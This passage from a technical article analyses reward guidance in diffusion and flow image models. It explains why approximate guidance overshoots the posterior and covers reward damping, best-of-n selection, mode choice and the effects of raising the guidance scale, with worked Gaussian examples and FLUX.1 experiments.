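| 5 | Approximate guidance, stochastic | 3.00 | 0.22 | −0.05 | 5.52 |

At λ = 1, both samplers get more reward than the posterior and move further from the pretrained model, so both over-optimise. At λ = 5, the deterministic sampler overshoots the best output so far that its average reward is lower than the posterior's, even though it has lost almost all its variety. Adding fresh noise makes both the overshoot and the loss of variety much milder. The near-total collapse at λ = 5 therefore depends on using the deterministic sampler, but both samplers produce too high a mean and too small a spread.

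A change of variables shows how the deterministic sampler reaches these numbers. Let c = 1 − v, the share of the finished output's variance that the noisy state already determines, which rises from 0 to 1 during sampling. Let y be the noisy state divided by its standard deviation in the unguided model. Without guidance, y stays constant, and its value at c = 1 is the finished output. The average ending is √c × y. Approximate guidance changes y according to

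dy/dc = −λ (y − a/√c)

and exact guidance according to

dy/dc = −λ (y − a/√c) / (1 + 2λ(1 − c))

Approximate guidance shrinks the gap between two samples that start from different noise by a factor of e^(−λ) over the whole run, which gives a variance of e^(−2λ). Exact guidance shrinks the gap less, by a factor of 1/√(1 + 2λ), which gives the posterior's variance of 1/(1 + 2λ).

The equations also explain why the mean can exceed a. Guidance pulls y toward a/√c, which lies beyond a until the very end. When c = 0.25, for instance, the noisy state determines only part of the ending, so y must be 2a for the average ending to be a. Approximate guidance pulls y outward strongly while c is small, and too little time then remains to bring it back. The final mean exceeds a once λ is above about 0.85 and peaks at about 1.28a near λ = 2.3. It then slowly returns toward a as λ increases, because stronger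 guidance also brings y back faster.

### The missing discount

The two equations differ only in the denominator. In terms of the noisy state, the exact guidance term is

∇ log hₜ(xₜ) = −2λ (x̂ − a) ∇x̂ / (1 + 2λv)

Approximate guidance leaves out the factor 1/(1 + 2λv), which discounts the reward while the final sample is still uncertain. At the start of sampling, v = 1 and the factor is 1/3 for λ = 1 and 1/11 for λ = 5, so the approximate push is 3 or 11 times as strong as it should be. When v has fallen to 0.5, the push is still 2 or 6 times as strong as it should be. By the end, v is zero and the approximate and exact guidance agree.

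The reason for the discount is that exact guidance pushes from the ordinary average of the endings toward their reward-weighted average. In this example, the reward-weighted average is

(x̂ + 2λv a) / (1 + 2λv)

which always lies between x̂ and a. Suppose that a = 3, λ = 5 and sampling has just begun, so that x̂ = 0 and v = 1. The reward-weighted average is then 2.73, the posterior mean. The approximate push would be correct only if the reward-weighted average were 30, far beyond the best output. Some endings will land near a without any further push, and the exponential already gives them most of the weight. Moving the state therefore raises log hₜ by less than the reward of the average ending would suggest.

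Whether approximate guidance is too strong or too weak depends on how the reward curves. Here the reward flattens as it approaches its maximum, as any smooth reward does near a peak. If the reward is instead +x², and λ is small enough for the posterior to exist, the factor becomes 1/(1 − 2λv) and approximate guidance is too weak.

The Gaussian approximation includes a discount but may calculate it from the wrong variance. With λ = 1 and αₜ = σₜ = 0.5, it assumes v = 0.5. If the model's outputs have a variance of 4, the true v is 0.8 and the push is 30% too strong. If they have a variance of 0.25, the true v is 0.2 and the push is 30% too weak.

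Differentiating through the whole remaining run doesn't restore the discount either. Blasingame and Liu (2025), in *Greed Is Good*, describe guidance through the predicted output as a greedy version of this more compute-intensive procedure. Dandapanthula and Boffi solve the Gaussian example for one such procedure, flow map reward guidance, which follows the gradient of the reward at the endpoint of the unguided ODE. The outputs have mean (1 − e^(−πλ))a and variance e^(−2πλ), or 0.96a and 0.002 at λ = 1. The mean never passes a, but the outputs vary even less than with the k = 1 estimate.

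In flow models, another error can partly offset the overshoot. The theory of exact guidance requires that the look-ahead process add enough fresh noise to make the finished output independent of the starting noise. The schedule that guarantees this needs unlimited noise at the start, so practitioners use less. Dandapanthula and Boffi show that even exact guidance then misses the posterior, moving the mean too little and leaving too much variance.

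### Why more samples help slowly

An estimate from k sampled endings replaces x̂ in the factor (x̂ − a) with an average of the samples, weighted in proportion to exp(λ r). This would restore the discount if some of the samples had high enough rewards.

At the start of sampling with a = 3, the endings follow N(0, 1). The largest of eight draws is 1.42 on average, and a weighted average can't exceed the largest draw. At λ = 1, the exact reward-weighted average is 2, so the push from eight samples is on average at least 1.6 times too strong, compared with 3 times for one sample. At λ = 5, the exact average is 2.73, which only about one draw in 300 exceeds. The push from eight samples is then on average at least 5.8 times too strong, compared with 11 times for one sample.

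Dandapanthula and Boffi prove that, for Gaussian models with this kind of reward, using k samples instead of one moves the final distribution by at most a constant times √(log k). They measure the movement by the ∞-Wasserstein distance, which pairs the outputs of the two samplers as closely as possible and takes the largest distance within any pair. The limit holds because the largest of k Gaussian draws lies at most about √(2 log k) standard deviations above the mean.

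In one dimension, a few hundred samples may be enough to correct most of the error. But the error grows with the dimension of the data, while the constant in the bound doesn't. If the same error occurs in each of d independent directions, the distance between the approximate distribution and the posterior grows like √d. Log k must then grow at least in proportion to d, so the number of samples, k, must grow at least exponentially with d.

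### Restoring the discount

Dandapanthula and Boffi propose to put the discount back by changing the reward strength during sampling. They call this reward damping:

λₜ = λ / (1 + 2λvₜ)

vₜ = s² t² / (t² + (1 − t)² s²)

The second formula is for a flow model with αₜ = 1 − t and σₜ = t, and s is the standard deviation of the model's outputs. The strength starts low and rises to λ as the final output becomes certain. If the outputs follow a Gaussian with the same variance in every direction and the reward is −‖x − a‖², damping turns the average k = 1 gradient into the exact one. Damping requires no extra network evaluations.

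Lowering λ by a fixed amount can't match both the mean and the variance of the posterior, because the correct discount changes over the run. Suppose the target is the posterior for λ = 1, with mean 0.67a and variance 0.33. Running the k = 1 deterministic sampler with a strength of 0.44 gives the right mean but a variance of 0.41. A strength of 0.55 gives the right variance but a mean of 0.77a.

For non-Gaussian data, Dandapanthula and Boffi treat s as a setting to tune. There is no damping at s = 0, and damping increases with s. The 2 in the formula also comes from the curvature of their quadratic reward, so for a learned reward, tuning s has to correct for both a different curvature and an unknown spread.

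The first test of the schedule used a case where the posterior can be computed. One model produced points in the plane with a variance of 0.5 in each direction, the reward was highest at (0, 2.5), and λ was 3. In the direction of the reward, the posterior has a mean of 1.88 and a variance of 0.125, while the formulas for k = 1 give a mean of 3.07 and a variance of 0.025. The 200 samples clustered too tightly, as predicted. Increasing k did not help, but damping recovered the posterior.

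Damping also restored much of the spread within each mode in mixtures of two Gaussians, including those with unequal weights or tilted shapes. Choosing correctly between modes is a separate problem. When the reward had two peaks, damping only partly corrected the excess concentration. No exact formula was available for this case, so Dandapanthula and Boffi used a plug-in estimate with 1,000 samples as the reference.

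### Image tests with FLUX.1

Dandapanthula and Boffi then applied guidance to FLUX.1-dev, a text-to-image model with 12 billion parameters. They used three rewards: how blue the picture is, how bright a circle in the top right corner is compared with the rest of the picture, and ImageReward, a network trained to predict human preferences. They rescaled the guidance gradient to a fixed length before multiplying it by the reward strength. This is a common step for numerical stability, and they found that it has a slight damping effect of its own.

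With k = 1 and no damping, the brightness reward removed a welder from the picture, leaving more room for light. The blueness reward produced flat blue images without the artist and candles that the prompt asked for, and it washed the orange out of a fox's fur. Under ImageReward, an archaeologist lost the brush mentioned in the prompt. A market scene meant to become more vibrant got brighter lamps but stayed dull elsewhere, and a picture of a miner lacked the requested split between above and below ground. With damping, the missing people and objects were present, the fox stayed orange while its sweater and the background turned blue, and the miner's scene was split as requested.

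Dandapanthula and Boffi report that damping reduced these failures at least as much as using eight samples (k = 8) did. On a single GPU, an image took 7 to 15 seconds without guidance, 11 to 23 seconds with k = 1 and 37 to 76 seconds with k = 8.

The evidence for these improvements is mostly example pictures, four for each setting. Nobody knows what the exact posterior looks like for FLUX.1 with these rewards, and even a perfect sampler would produce very blue images at a high enough λ, so the pictures can't show that undamped guidance overshot the posterior.

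The settings also make it hard to credit the time-varying discount in particular. For four of the six prompts, the damped runs used λ = 100 and s = 0.1. The formula then gives a strength of 33 at the start and 35 at t = 0.3, so for most of the run damping was nearly the same as using a constant strength of about 33. For the market prompt, the damped run used λ = 100 and s = 0.05, which gives a strength of at least 67. The undamped run used a constant 50, so weaker guidance can't explain the difference between those two pictures. Measuring reward and image quality over many images, at matched strengths, would be a better test.

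### When the estimate is unbiased

The bias disappears in one simple case. Takakura and colleagues consider a Gaussian model with the linear reward r(x) = x. Each sampled ending is x̂ + √v εᵢ, where εᵢ is standard Gaussian noise, so the logarithm of the plug-in estimate is

log ĥₜ(xₜ) = λx̂ + log[(1/k) × (exp(λ√v ε₁) + … + exp(λ√v εₖ))]

The second term is random, but its gradient is zero because v is the same for every noisy state xₜ, so only λ∇x̂ remains. The exact value, log hₜ = λx̂ + λ²v/2, has the same gradient, so even a single sample gives exact guidance. Diffusion posterior sampling also gives exact guidance here, although it gets the value of hₜ wrong by a factor of exp(λ²v/2). A linear reward has no curvature, so no discount is needed, and damping would make the guidance too weak.

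REINFORCE, another estimator that many people use when the reward has no gradient, fails for the same reason. It weights the sampled endings by exp(λ r) and pushes xₜ toward endings with large weights. With one sample, the normalised weight is 1 whatever the reward, so the average push is zero.

Takakura and colleagues found that REINFORCE had a large bias for a standard normal model at t = 0.5 with λ = 5. They used up to 32 endings per estimate and repeated each estimate 512 times at 128 noisy states. In this setting, the exact reward-weighted average lies 3.5 standard deviations above the ordinary average, but the largest of 32 endings lies on average only 2.1 above it. Even with 32 endings, the estimate therefore misses at least 40% of the push on average. Finite-sample bias can make guidance too weak as well as too strong, depending on how a method estimates the gradient.

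A linear reward doesn't remove the bias unless the possible endings are also Gaussian. The bias remains, for example, when r(x) = x and the data consist only of −1 and +1. At the noisy state xₜ = 0, again with αₜ = 0.6 and σₜ = 0.8, the exact guidance term is 0.71 for λ = 1 and 0.94 for λ = 5, while diffusion posterior sampling gives 0.94 and 4.69. The exact term levels off because the reward-weighted average can't exceed +1, the largest value in the data, but the approximate term keeps growing in proportion to λ. The blueness and brightness rewards are also linear in an image's pixel values, but FLUX.1 denoises a compressed code that a nonlinear decoder turns into pixels, and its possible endings are not Gaussian.

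## Why does guidance fail to find better regions far away?

The overshoot described so far happens inside a single mode. A model of real data usually has many modes, and the reward should also change how often the sampler ends in each. Under the posterior, a mode's probability is proportional to its probability under the pretrained model times the average of exp(λ r) over the outputs in that mode. Approximate guidance often gets these proportions wrong, so the average reward can be higher than the posterior's within each mode but lower over all samples.

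Without guidance, diffusion models handle separate modes well. *Diffusion models recover accurate mixture weights despite score function insensitivity* (2026) compares a diffusion sampler with Langevin sampling, an older method that uses only the score of the clean data, on a mixture of two distant Gaussians. Even a very long Langevin run got the relative sizes of the two modes wrong, while the diffusion sampler got them right with both an exact and a learned score. A diffusion sampler starts from noise, where the modes overlap, and its state settles into one of them as the noise decreases.

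### How exact guidance chooses between modes

For a mixture of Gaussians, Dandapanthula and Boffi derive the score that an exactly guided sampler follows. It is a weighted average over the modes:

guided score = sum over modes i of wᵢ × (score of mode i + guidance within mode i)

The weight wᵢ is proportional to the probability that the noisy state xₜ will end in mode i, multiplied by the average of exp(λ r) over its possible endings in that mode. An unlikely mode can therefore dominate the sum if its reward is high enough.

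Suppose two equally common modes are centred on −5 and +5, each with standard deviation 1, and the reward is lower by R in the negative mode, with λR = 10. In a flow model at t = 0.9, the state xₜ = −2 has an 8% chance of ending in the positive mode without guidance. Weighting by the exponentiated reward shrinks the negative mode's relative weight by a factor of 22,000, so the positive mode gets 99.9% of the total. The exact guidance term is 1.12 at this state and 0.61 at xₜ = 0, so the push is stronger at the state closer to the low-reward mode.

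This works only while the noise is high. By t = 0.5, a typical state in the negative mode is near −2.5, and its chance of ending in the positive mode is below one in ten billion. Even the factor of 22,000 is too small to offset that, so the exact push is practically zero. An exact sampler has to steer nearly all its trajectories toward the better mode before this point.

### What the plug-in estimate misses

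For the reward −‖x − a‖², Dandapanthula and Boffi show that the average push from one sampled ending x₀ is

−2λ E[Jᵀ (x₀ − a)]

where J is the derivative of the sampled ending with respect to xₜ. The reward enters only through the distance between the sampled ending and a. When nearly all endings lie in the current mode, they argue, a distant mode contributes a negligible amount, however high its reward.

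A distant mode's contribution to the guidance grows with its reward, but far too slowly. For a smooth reward, guidance computed from one sampled ending equals, on average, the gradient of λ times the expected reward. Suppose a distant mode has a one-in-a-million chance of being the ending, and its reward is higher than the current mode's by D, with λD = 20. Since exp(20) is about 485 million, that mode counts 485 times as much as the current one in the look-ahead function. But it raises λ times the expected reward by only 0.00002.

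The same approximation can push too hard while the state could still end up in either mode. When the two modes are equally likely and λD = 10, a smooth reward that is nearly constant within each mode gives an average push about five times the exact one. Approximate guidance can therefore push the state too strongly towards one mode early on, then fail to correct it if that mode is the wrong one.

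Sampling more endings helps only if some of them reach the better mode. If each ending has a 1% chance of reaching it, eight endings all miss it 92% of the time. The estimate then contains no information about the reward there.

### Two modes and a step-shaped reward

Dandapanthula and Boffi prove a sharper result for a reward with a sudden step. The model again has two equally common Gaussian modes, one on each side of zero. The reward is 0 for positive outputs and −R for negative ones.

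Under the pretrained model, each side has probability 1/2. The posterior multiplies the negative side by exp(−λR), so the probability of a positive output becomes

(1/2) / (1/2 + exp(−λR)/2) = 1 / (1 + exp(−λR))

This approaches 1 as R grows, whereas plug-in guidance gives 1/2 for every R and every finite number of sampled endings. The reward is flat everywhere except at zero, and a sampled ending has zero probability of landing exactly there. The reward's gradient at the sampled endings is therefore zero, so the guided sampler is identical to the unguided one. In this symmetric example, a deterministic trajectory never crosses zero, so the sign of the starting noise determines which mode it reaches.

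The chance of a positive ending changes smoothly with xₜ, so the look-ahead function has no step. Exact guidance therefore has a useful gradient even though the reward has none.

A simulation matched the proof. With modes at −5 and +5, λ = 5 and R = 1, guidance with one sampled ending produced a positive output 50.2% of the time, whereas the posterior probability of a positive output is 99.3%.

Some forms of guidance, such as REINFORCE, don't need the reward's gradient. Takakura and colleagues tried such estimators on a similar problem, with modes at −3 and +3 and a reward of 10 for positive outputs. Guidance that estimated the exact term from a finite number of endings still sometimes chose the wrong mode. Their method, which follows the gradient of the expected reward, chose the right mode but did not match the posterior. A version with an added penalty for leaving the pretrained distribution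 nearly matched it. The result of exactly 1/2 therefore applies to methods that differentiate the reward, although the others can also fail when their samples miss a mode.

### Errors with smooth rewards

Step-shaped rewards are an extreme case, but diffusion posterior sampling also gets modes wrong when the reward is smooth. In *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?*, Burns and Fridovich-Keil (2026) tested this method on small reconstruction problems with Gaussian measurement noise. They represented the prior by a finite set of examples, which let them compute an accurate posterior at each noise level. They also gave the sampler the prior's exact score, so errors in a trained network could not explain the results.

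In three of six problems with nonlinear measurements, the sampler missed modes of the posterior. In the other three, it produced outputs from modes of the prior that the measurement had ruled out. Where it found the right modes, it often gave them the wrong proportions. Adjusting the strength of guidance for each problem corrected some of these errors but not all.

Methods that put a Gaussian around the average ending had a related problem, even when the measurements were linear and the posterior had only one mode. They overestimated the posterior's spread, and some of their samples drifted to places where the prior's score dominated. These samples then followed the prior into modes that contradicted the measurement. Burns and Fridovich-Keil warn that this could lead a medical scanner to return a tumour-free image from measurements of a tumour.

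### How best-of-n works

A simple way to reach other modes is to start again from fresh noise. Best-of-n sampling, which needs no gradient, generates n complete outputs independently and keeps the one with the highest reward. In the two-mode example, it fails only if all n outputs are negative, so it returns a positive output with probability 1 − 2^(−n). Dandapanthula and Boffi ran 1,000 groups of guided trajectories and measured success rates of 74.0% for n = 2, 93.1% for n = 4 and 99.6% for n = 8, close to the predicted 75.0%, 93.8% and 99.6%.

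The distance that best-of-n moves from the original sampler has a simple formula when no two outputs have the same reward. Let u be an output's rank, meaning the fraction of the sampler's outputs that score no higher. For an ordinary output, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n outputs has a rank below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its rank has density n uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence is the average logarithm of this density:

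log n + (n − 1) × (average of log u) = log n − (n − 1)/n

because the average of log u for the best of n is −1/n. For n = 16, this comes to 1.84 nats.

Many papers on language models treated this formula as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proves that it is only an upper bound. Its counterexample is a simple case of the two-mode problem, with two equally likely outputs whose rewards are 0 and 1. The true KL divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extends the bound to a wider class of models, which Beirami and colleagues note includes diffusion models.

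The bound limits the distance from the sampler that produced the candidates. If that sampler is already guided, the selected output can be much further from the pretrained model than the bound.

### Why best-of-n is not the posterior

The probability 1 − 2^(−n) doesn't depend on λ or R, because best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards. Doubling every reward moves the posterior further toward the better mode but doesn't change the results of best-of-n. Once n exceeds log₂(1 + exp(λR)), best-of-n samples land in the better mode more often than posterior samples do.

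| λR | Posterior probability of the better mode | Smallest n for which best-of-n exceeds it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 2 |
| 2 | 88.1% | 4 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 8 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 15 |

Best-of-n also over-optimises beyond that n. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) notes that best-of-n does not necessarily approximate the posterior at finite n.

Small changes to best-of-n bring it closer to the posterior. Soft best-of-n chooses among the n candidates at random, with probabilities proportional to exp(λ r). With n = 8 and λR = 5, it returns the better mode 98.7% of the time, slightly less than the posterior's 99.3%. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) proves that, for bounded rewards, its shortfall in average reward relative to the posterior shrinks at least as fast as 1/n. Best-of-Poisson instead draws the number of candidates from a Poisson distribution. If rewards are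 uniform between 0 and 1 and the average number of candidates is λ, the highest reward has a density proportional to exp(λ r), the same as the reward's density under the posterior. The only discrepancy comes from occasionally drawing zero candidates.

### The checkerboard experiment

Dandapanthula and Boffi tested guidance and best-of-n together on a model that produces points spread evenly over the 18 filled squares of a checkerboard. The reward was a smooth bump of height 1 and width 1.5, centred on (0.5, 0.5), and λ was 10. For comparison, they drew exact posterior samples by picking random points on the filled squares and accepting each with probability exp(λ(r − 1)).

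This reward has a gradient everywhere, but the gradient fades with distance. At three widths from the centre, it is about 18 times weaker than at one width. The table gives the average reward and total variance (the sum of the variances in the two directions) that Dandapanthula and Boffi report for 5,000 samples per method.

| Method | Average reward | Total variance |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 0.914 | 0.457 |
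| Guidance, k = 1 | 0.764 | 1.930 |
| Guidance, k = 8 | 0.804 | 1.397 |
| Best of 2 guided samples | 0.914 | 0.520 |
| Best of 4 guided samples | 0.978 | 0.107 |
| Best of 4 guided samples, with damping | 0.920 | 0.429 |

Guidance alone produced samples with less reward than the posterior and far too much spread, because many of them stayed in distant squares. Using eight sampled endings per step helped less than generating two samples and keeping the better one. Keeping the best of four gave more reward than the posterior but less than a quarter of its variance. Damping, which weakens guidance early in sampling, brought reward and variance back close to the posterior's exact values.

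The best n depends on λ and on how much probability the good squares have, so two or four may not be best in other cases. Two distributions can also have the same average reward and total variance but give individual squares different probabilities.

### Legible text in FLUX.1 images

For a realistic test, Dandapanthula and Boffi prompted FLUX.1 to generate a roadside diner with a neon sign reading "ECLIPSE DINER". They then asked Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model, whether the image clearly showed a neon sign with "ECLIPSE" as the main readable text. The reward was the log-probability of "Yes" minus that of "No". They generated 20 images with each method. The table shows the average probability of "Yes" for a single image and for the best of 4 or 16.

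| Method | One image | Best of 4 | Best of 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidance | 0.781 | 0.885 | 0.904 |
| Guidance, k = 1 | 0.626 | 0.840 | 0.901 |
| Guidance, k = 8 | 0.776 | 0.881 | 0.910 |
| Guidance, k = 1, with damping | 0.826 | 0.887 | 0.914 |

Undamped guidance with k = 1 lowered the score it was meant to raise. Selecting the best of several images improved the score for every method, and with the best of 16, the differences between methods were smaller than the statistical uncertainty. Generating four unguided images generally takes less time than generating one guided image with k = 8, yet the best of the four averaged 0.885, against 0.776 for the guided image.

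Dandapanthula and Boffi conclude that the starting noise largely determines whether the sign is legible, just as it determines the mode in the two-Gaussian example. The scores are consistent with that explanation but do not establish it, since nobody can list the modes of FLUX.1. The vision-language model's gradient may instead be a poor guide to drawing letters. The k = 1 runs without damping also used twice the reward strength of the k = 8 runs, so the difference in their results may not come from the number of sampled endings. Because the same vision-language model chose the images and scored them, selection was bound to raise the score. A second prompt, for a display reading "NEXT TRAIN MARS", gave a similar pattern in the example pictures.

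### When good regions are rare

Best-of-n did well in these tests because good outputs were common. *Parallel Tempering Initial Sampling in Inference-Time Reward Alignment* (Oh, Kim and Lee, 2026) studies harder requests, such as placing several objects in specified boxes or drawing an exact number of them. Its samplers search for good starting noise in small steps. A search that has put two of four objects in the right boxes can get stuck, because fixing the others would require a large change that temporarily lowers the reward. The paper argues that running several independent searches and keeping the best result relies on one of them happening to start near a good solution.

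The number of candidates needed grows quickly as good regions become rarer. Suppose the better mode has a probability of 0.1% under the pretrained model, and λR = 10. The posterior gives it a probability of 95.7%, but best-of-16 finds it only 1.6% of the time. Matching the posterior would take about 3,100 candidates for every output kept.

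## What does turning up the guidance scale do?

With the exact guidance term ∇ log hₜ, a guidance scale of γ = 1 and small enough steps, a sampler draws from the posterior for reward strength λ. Most users set γ higher to give the reward more weight. Multiplying the guidance term by γ generally gives a different distribution from the tempered posterior with reward strength γλ, although many papers describe the result as that posterior. Often the distribution matches no posterior at any λ.

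### Where the power belongs

Raising the reward strength from λ to γλ means raising exp(λ r) to the power γ for each finished output. The look-ahead function for the tempered posterior is therefore

E[exp(λ r(x₀))^γ | xₜ]

A sampler that multiplies the guidance term by γ follows the gradient of γ log hₜ. This is equivalent to averaging first and raising the average to the power γ:

(E[exp(λ r(x₀)) | xₜ])^γ

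Geyfman and colleagues prove that, unless the likelihood is constant, the two expressions differ at every intermediate noise level for every positive γ other than 1. The same problem affects classifier-free guidance. The difference between the scores with and without the label gives the guidance term for γ = 1, but the right term for γ = 5 would require a model of the tempered distribution itself.

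A difference in value affects the guidance only if it changes the gradient of the logarithm. It doesn't change the gradient with a Gaussian model and a linear reward, because the exact guidance term is then proportional to λ, and multiplying the term by γ is the same as multiplying λ by γ.

More usually, multiplying the guidance term makes it larger than the exact term for the multiplied reward, as in the earlier model with only two outputs, −1 and +1. With a reward of 1 for +1 and 0 for −1, the exact guidance term at xₜ = 0 was 0.43 for λ = 1. Five times that is 2.17, but the exact term for λ = 5 is only 0.92.

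*What does guidance do?* (Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues, 2024) describes the mistake as assuming that the order of tilting and adding noise doesn't matter. Sampling the tempered posterior requires the score of a distribution that has been tilted and then noised, but scaled guidance uses the score of one that has been noised and then tilted.

The earlier Gaussian example, with the reward −(x − a)², shows the difference when λ = 1 and γ = 5. Tilting first gives a variance of 1/11, and adding noise with αₜ² = σₜ² = 0.5 brings it to 0.55. Noising first and tilting afterwards gives 0.29. The noise alone has a variance of 0.5, so no clean data could produce a variance of 0.29 at this noise level. The scaled score is therefore not the score of any noised dataset, and the usual proof that a diffusion sampler ends at the right distribution no longer applies.

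### The Gaussian example with exact guidance

The deterministic sampler's result can be worked out exactly for this example. As before, y is the rescaled noisy state and c rises from 0 to 1 during sampling. With λ = 1 and the exact guidance term multiplied by γ, the sampler follows

dy/dc = −γ (y − a/√c) / (3 − 2c)

The gap between two samples that start from different noise shrinks by the exponential of −γ times the integral of 1/(3 − 2c) from 0 to 1. The integral is ½ log 3, so the gap shrinks by a factor of 3^(−γ/2). The starting noise has a variance of 1, so the outputs have a variance of (1/3)^γ. Starting from y = 0 gives their mean:

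mean = 2γa × ∫₀¹ (3 − 2u²)^(−1−γ/2) du

At γ = 1, these formulas give the posterior's mean of 0.67a and variance of 0.33. At γ = 5, they give a mean of 94a/81, or 1.16a, and a variance of 1/243, or 0.004, whereas the tempered posterior has a mean of 0.91a and a variance of 0.091.

The stochastic sampler gives a mean of (1 − 3^(−γ))a and a variance of (1 − 3^(1−2γ))/(4γ − 2). The table compares the three distributions for a = 3.

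| γ | Distribution | Mean | Standard deviation | Average reward | KL from the pretrained model (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All three | 2.00 | 0.58 | −1.33 | 2.22 |
| 2 | Tempered posterior | 2.40 | 0.45 | −0.56 | 3.28 |
| 2 | Scaled guidance, deterministic | 2.94 | 0.33 | −0.12 | 4.96 |
| 2 | Scaled guidance, stochastic | 2.67 | 0.40 | −0.27 | 4.05 |
| 5 | Tempered posterior | 2.73 | 0.30 | −0.17 | 4.46 |
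| 5 | Scaled guidance, deterministic | 3.48 | 0.06 | −0.24 | 8.31 |
| 5 | Scaled guidance, stochastic | 2.99 | 0.24 | −0.06 | 5.44 |

At γ = 2, both samplers already achieve higher reward than the tempered posterior and move further from the pretrained model. This is the same over-optimisation that approximate guidance causes, even though the guidance term here is exact. The deterministic sampler's results don't match the posterior for any other λ either. At γ = 2, their variance matches the posterior for λ = 4, but their mean matches the posterior for λ = 23. At γ = 5, their mean lies beyond a, where no posterior with this reward can have its mean.

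The cause is again that the guidance term is not discounted enough. The exact term for λ = 1 includes the factor 1/(1 + 2v), where v is the variance of the possible endings, while the exact term for λ = 5 includes 1/(1 + 10v). Multiplying the λ = 1 term by 5 leaves the factor at 1/(1 + 2v), so the push is 3.7 times too strong at the start, 3 times too strong when v = 0.5, and correct only at the end.

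### Denoising and sharpening

In the table, the deterministic and stochastic samplers agree at γ = 1 and disagree at higher scales. Bradley and Nakkiran (2024), in *Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector*, prove the same for classifier-free guidance. In their example, the outputs have a mean of zero, with a variance of 2 without the label and 1 with it. At γ = 5, the tempered distribution has a variance of 0.33, but the stochastic sampler gives 0.22 and the deterministic one 0.06. The output distribution therefore depends on the sampler as well as the guidance scale.

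For Gaussians with variance V without the label and V′ with it, the deterministic sampler's guided outputs have variance V × (V′/V)^γ. Each extra unit of γ shrinks this variance by the same factor. At large γ, the variances of the tempered distribution and the stochastic sampler's outputs fall only in proportion to 1/γ.

Bradley and Nakkiran also split each small step of the stochastic sampler into two parts. The first is an ordinary deterministic denoising step for the model with the label, without any extra guidance. The second is a step of Langevin dynamics, which moves the state along a score and adds fresh noise. If a sampler repeated this second step long enough at one noise level, the states would settle into the distribution with that score, which is proportional to

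pₜ(x)^(1−γ′) × pₜ(x | y)^(γ′), where γ′ = 2γ − 1

The proof compares coefficients. The stochastic sampler adds g² times the guided score, which is γ times the score with the label plus (1 − γ) times the score without it. The denoising step accounts for ½g² times the score with the label. Subtracting this leaves ½g² times a guided score with scale 2γ − 1.

At a guidance scale of 5, the sampler thus alternates between denoising and sharpening toward a power of 9. In the Gaussian example, the stochastic sampler's variance of 0.056 is close to the 0.053 of the posterior for λ = 9, but its mean is 0.996a, compared with 0.947a for that posterior. With only one Langevin step at each noise level, the states do not fully settle before the noise level changes. Bradley and Nakkiran built the two-part sampler for Stable Diffusion XL, a text-to-image model, and obtained images similar to those from ordinary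 guidance.

### Classes that do not overlap

Suppose two classes have no outputs in common. A perfect classifier gives every output a probability of either 1 or 0 for the desired class, and raising 1 or 0 to a power changes nothing. The tempered posterior is therefore the ordinary distribution of the class at every scale.

Chidambaram and colleagues prove that raising γ nevertheless changes the deterministic sampler's outputs. In their theorem, one class covers an interval of positive numbers and the other covers its mirror image. As γ grows, nearly all samples end up near the edge of the desired class that is furthest from the other class. The theorem assumes perfect scores, so training errors don't cause this effect.

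The guidance term pushes samples away from the other class because the classes overlap in noisy states, even though the clean data don't. The further a noisy state lies from the other class, the more likely it is to end in the desired one. At γ = 1, the guidance term steers each sample just enough to produce the class distribution. At higher scales, it also moves samples that would have reached the class anyway.

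If the classes are the Gaussians N(1, 1) and N(−1, 1), they have no edge at which samples could stop. Chidambaram and colleagues prove that, when the guidance scale γ is large enough, nearly all samples exceed √(γ − 1). If γ = 101 is large enough for the theorem to apply, nearly all samples lie above 10, whereas the tempered posterior peaks at about 2.5.

A third theorem by Chidambaram and colleagues concerns errors in the learned scores. For any average squared error ε above zero, they construct two classes and a pair of slightly wrong scores for which a large enough γ sends nearly all samples outside the range of the data. Guided trajectories first move past the edge of the data and then return. Ordinary sampling rarely visits states out there, so errors in those states hardly affect the average error, but they can stop a guided trajectory from returning.

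The scale needed for this failure grows only like the square root of log log(1/ε), apart from smaller factors. Reducing ε from one in a million to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ would raise the required scale by a factor of about 1.4. But the theorem is about errors chosen to cause this failure, so it shows that a very small average error does not guarantee safety at high scales, not that real networks make such errors.

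Chidambaram and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in trained models. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, trajectories swung out and came back at high scales. The digits looked best at γ = 4, the largest scale they tried that did not cause this. On ImageNet, trajectories did not swing back even at γ = 25, perhaps because its classes are not cleanly separated. But strong guidance produced pixel values outside the valid range, and the images looked best at γ = 5, the largest scale without such values. They judged the images by eye and call the ImageNet test a minimal demonstration.

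### Exact formulas for the guided distribution

In 2026, Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derived a formula for what the deterministic sampler draws from, assuming perfect scores. In the notation used here, it reads

guided density ∝ tempered density × exp(−½ γ(γ − 1) × ∫ g(t)² ‖∇ log hₜ(xₜ)‖² dt)

The integral runs along the path xₜ that ends at the output x. When γ is above 1, outputs whose paths had a large guidance term become rarer. This fits the case of separate classes, where paths that end near the other class pass through states where the label is still uncertain.

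The formula agrees with the Gaussian example. At γ = 5, the tempered posterior has a precision (one divided by the variance) of 11. The integral along the sampler's paths adds 232, for a total of 243, which matches the sampler's output variance of 1/243. The formula is harder to use for real models, because one must trace the path back from each output.

Jiang and Ma tested the formula on ten points spaced evenly around a circle, where four neighbouring points had twice the conditional probability of the other six. Tempering would make these four more common while keeping them equally common. But in 200,000 guided samples at γ = 9, the rarest of the four appeared only 0.099 times as often as the most common. The two at the ends of the group, next to the less favoured points, were much rarer than the two in the middle. The formula predicted the frequencies of all ten points to within a total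 error of about 2%.

Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* that image models produce much poorer pictures without a label than with one. They therefore represent the unlabelled model by a single Gaussian centred at μ and the labelled model by a mixture of several Gaussians. All the Gaussians have the same covariance, and the mixture's modes are equally far from μ when measured in units of that covariance.

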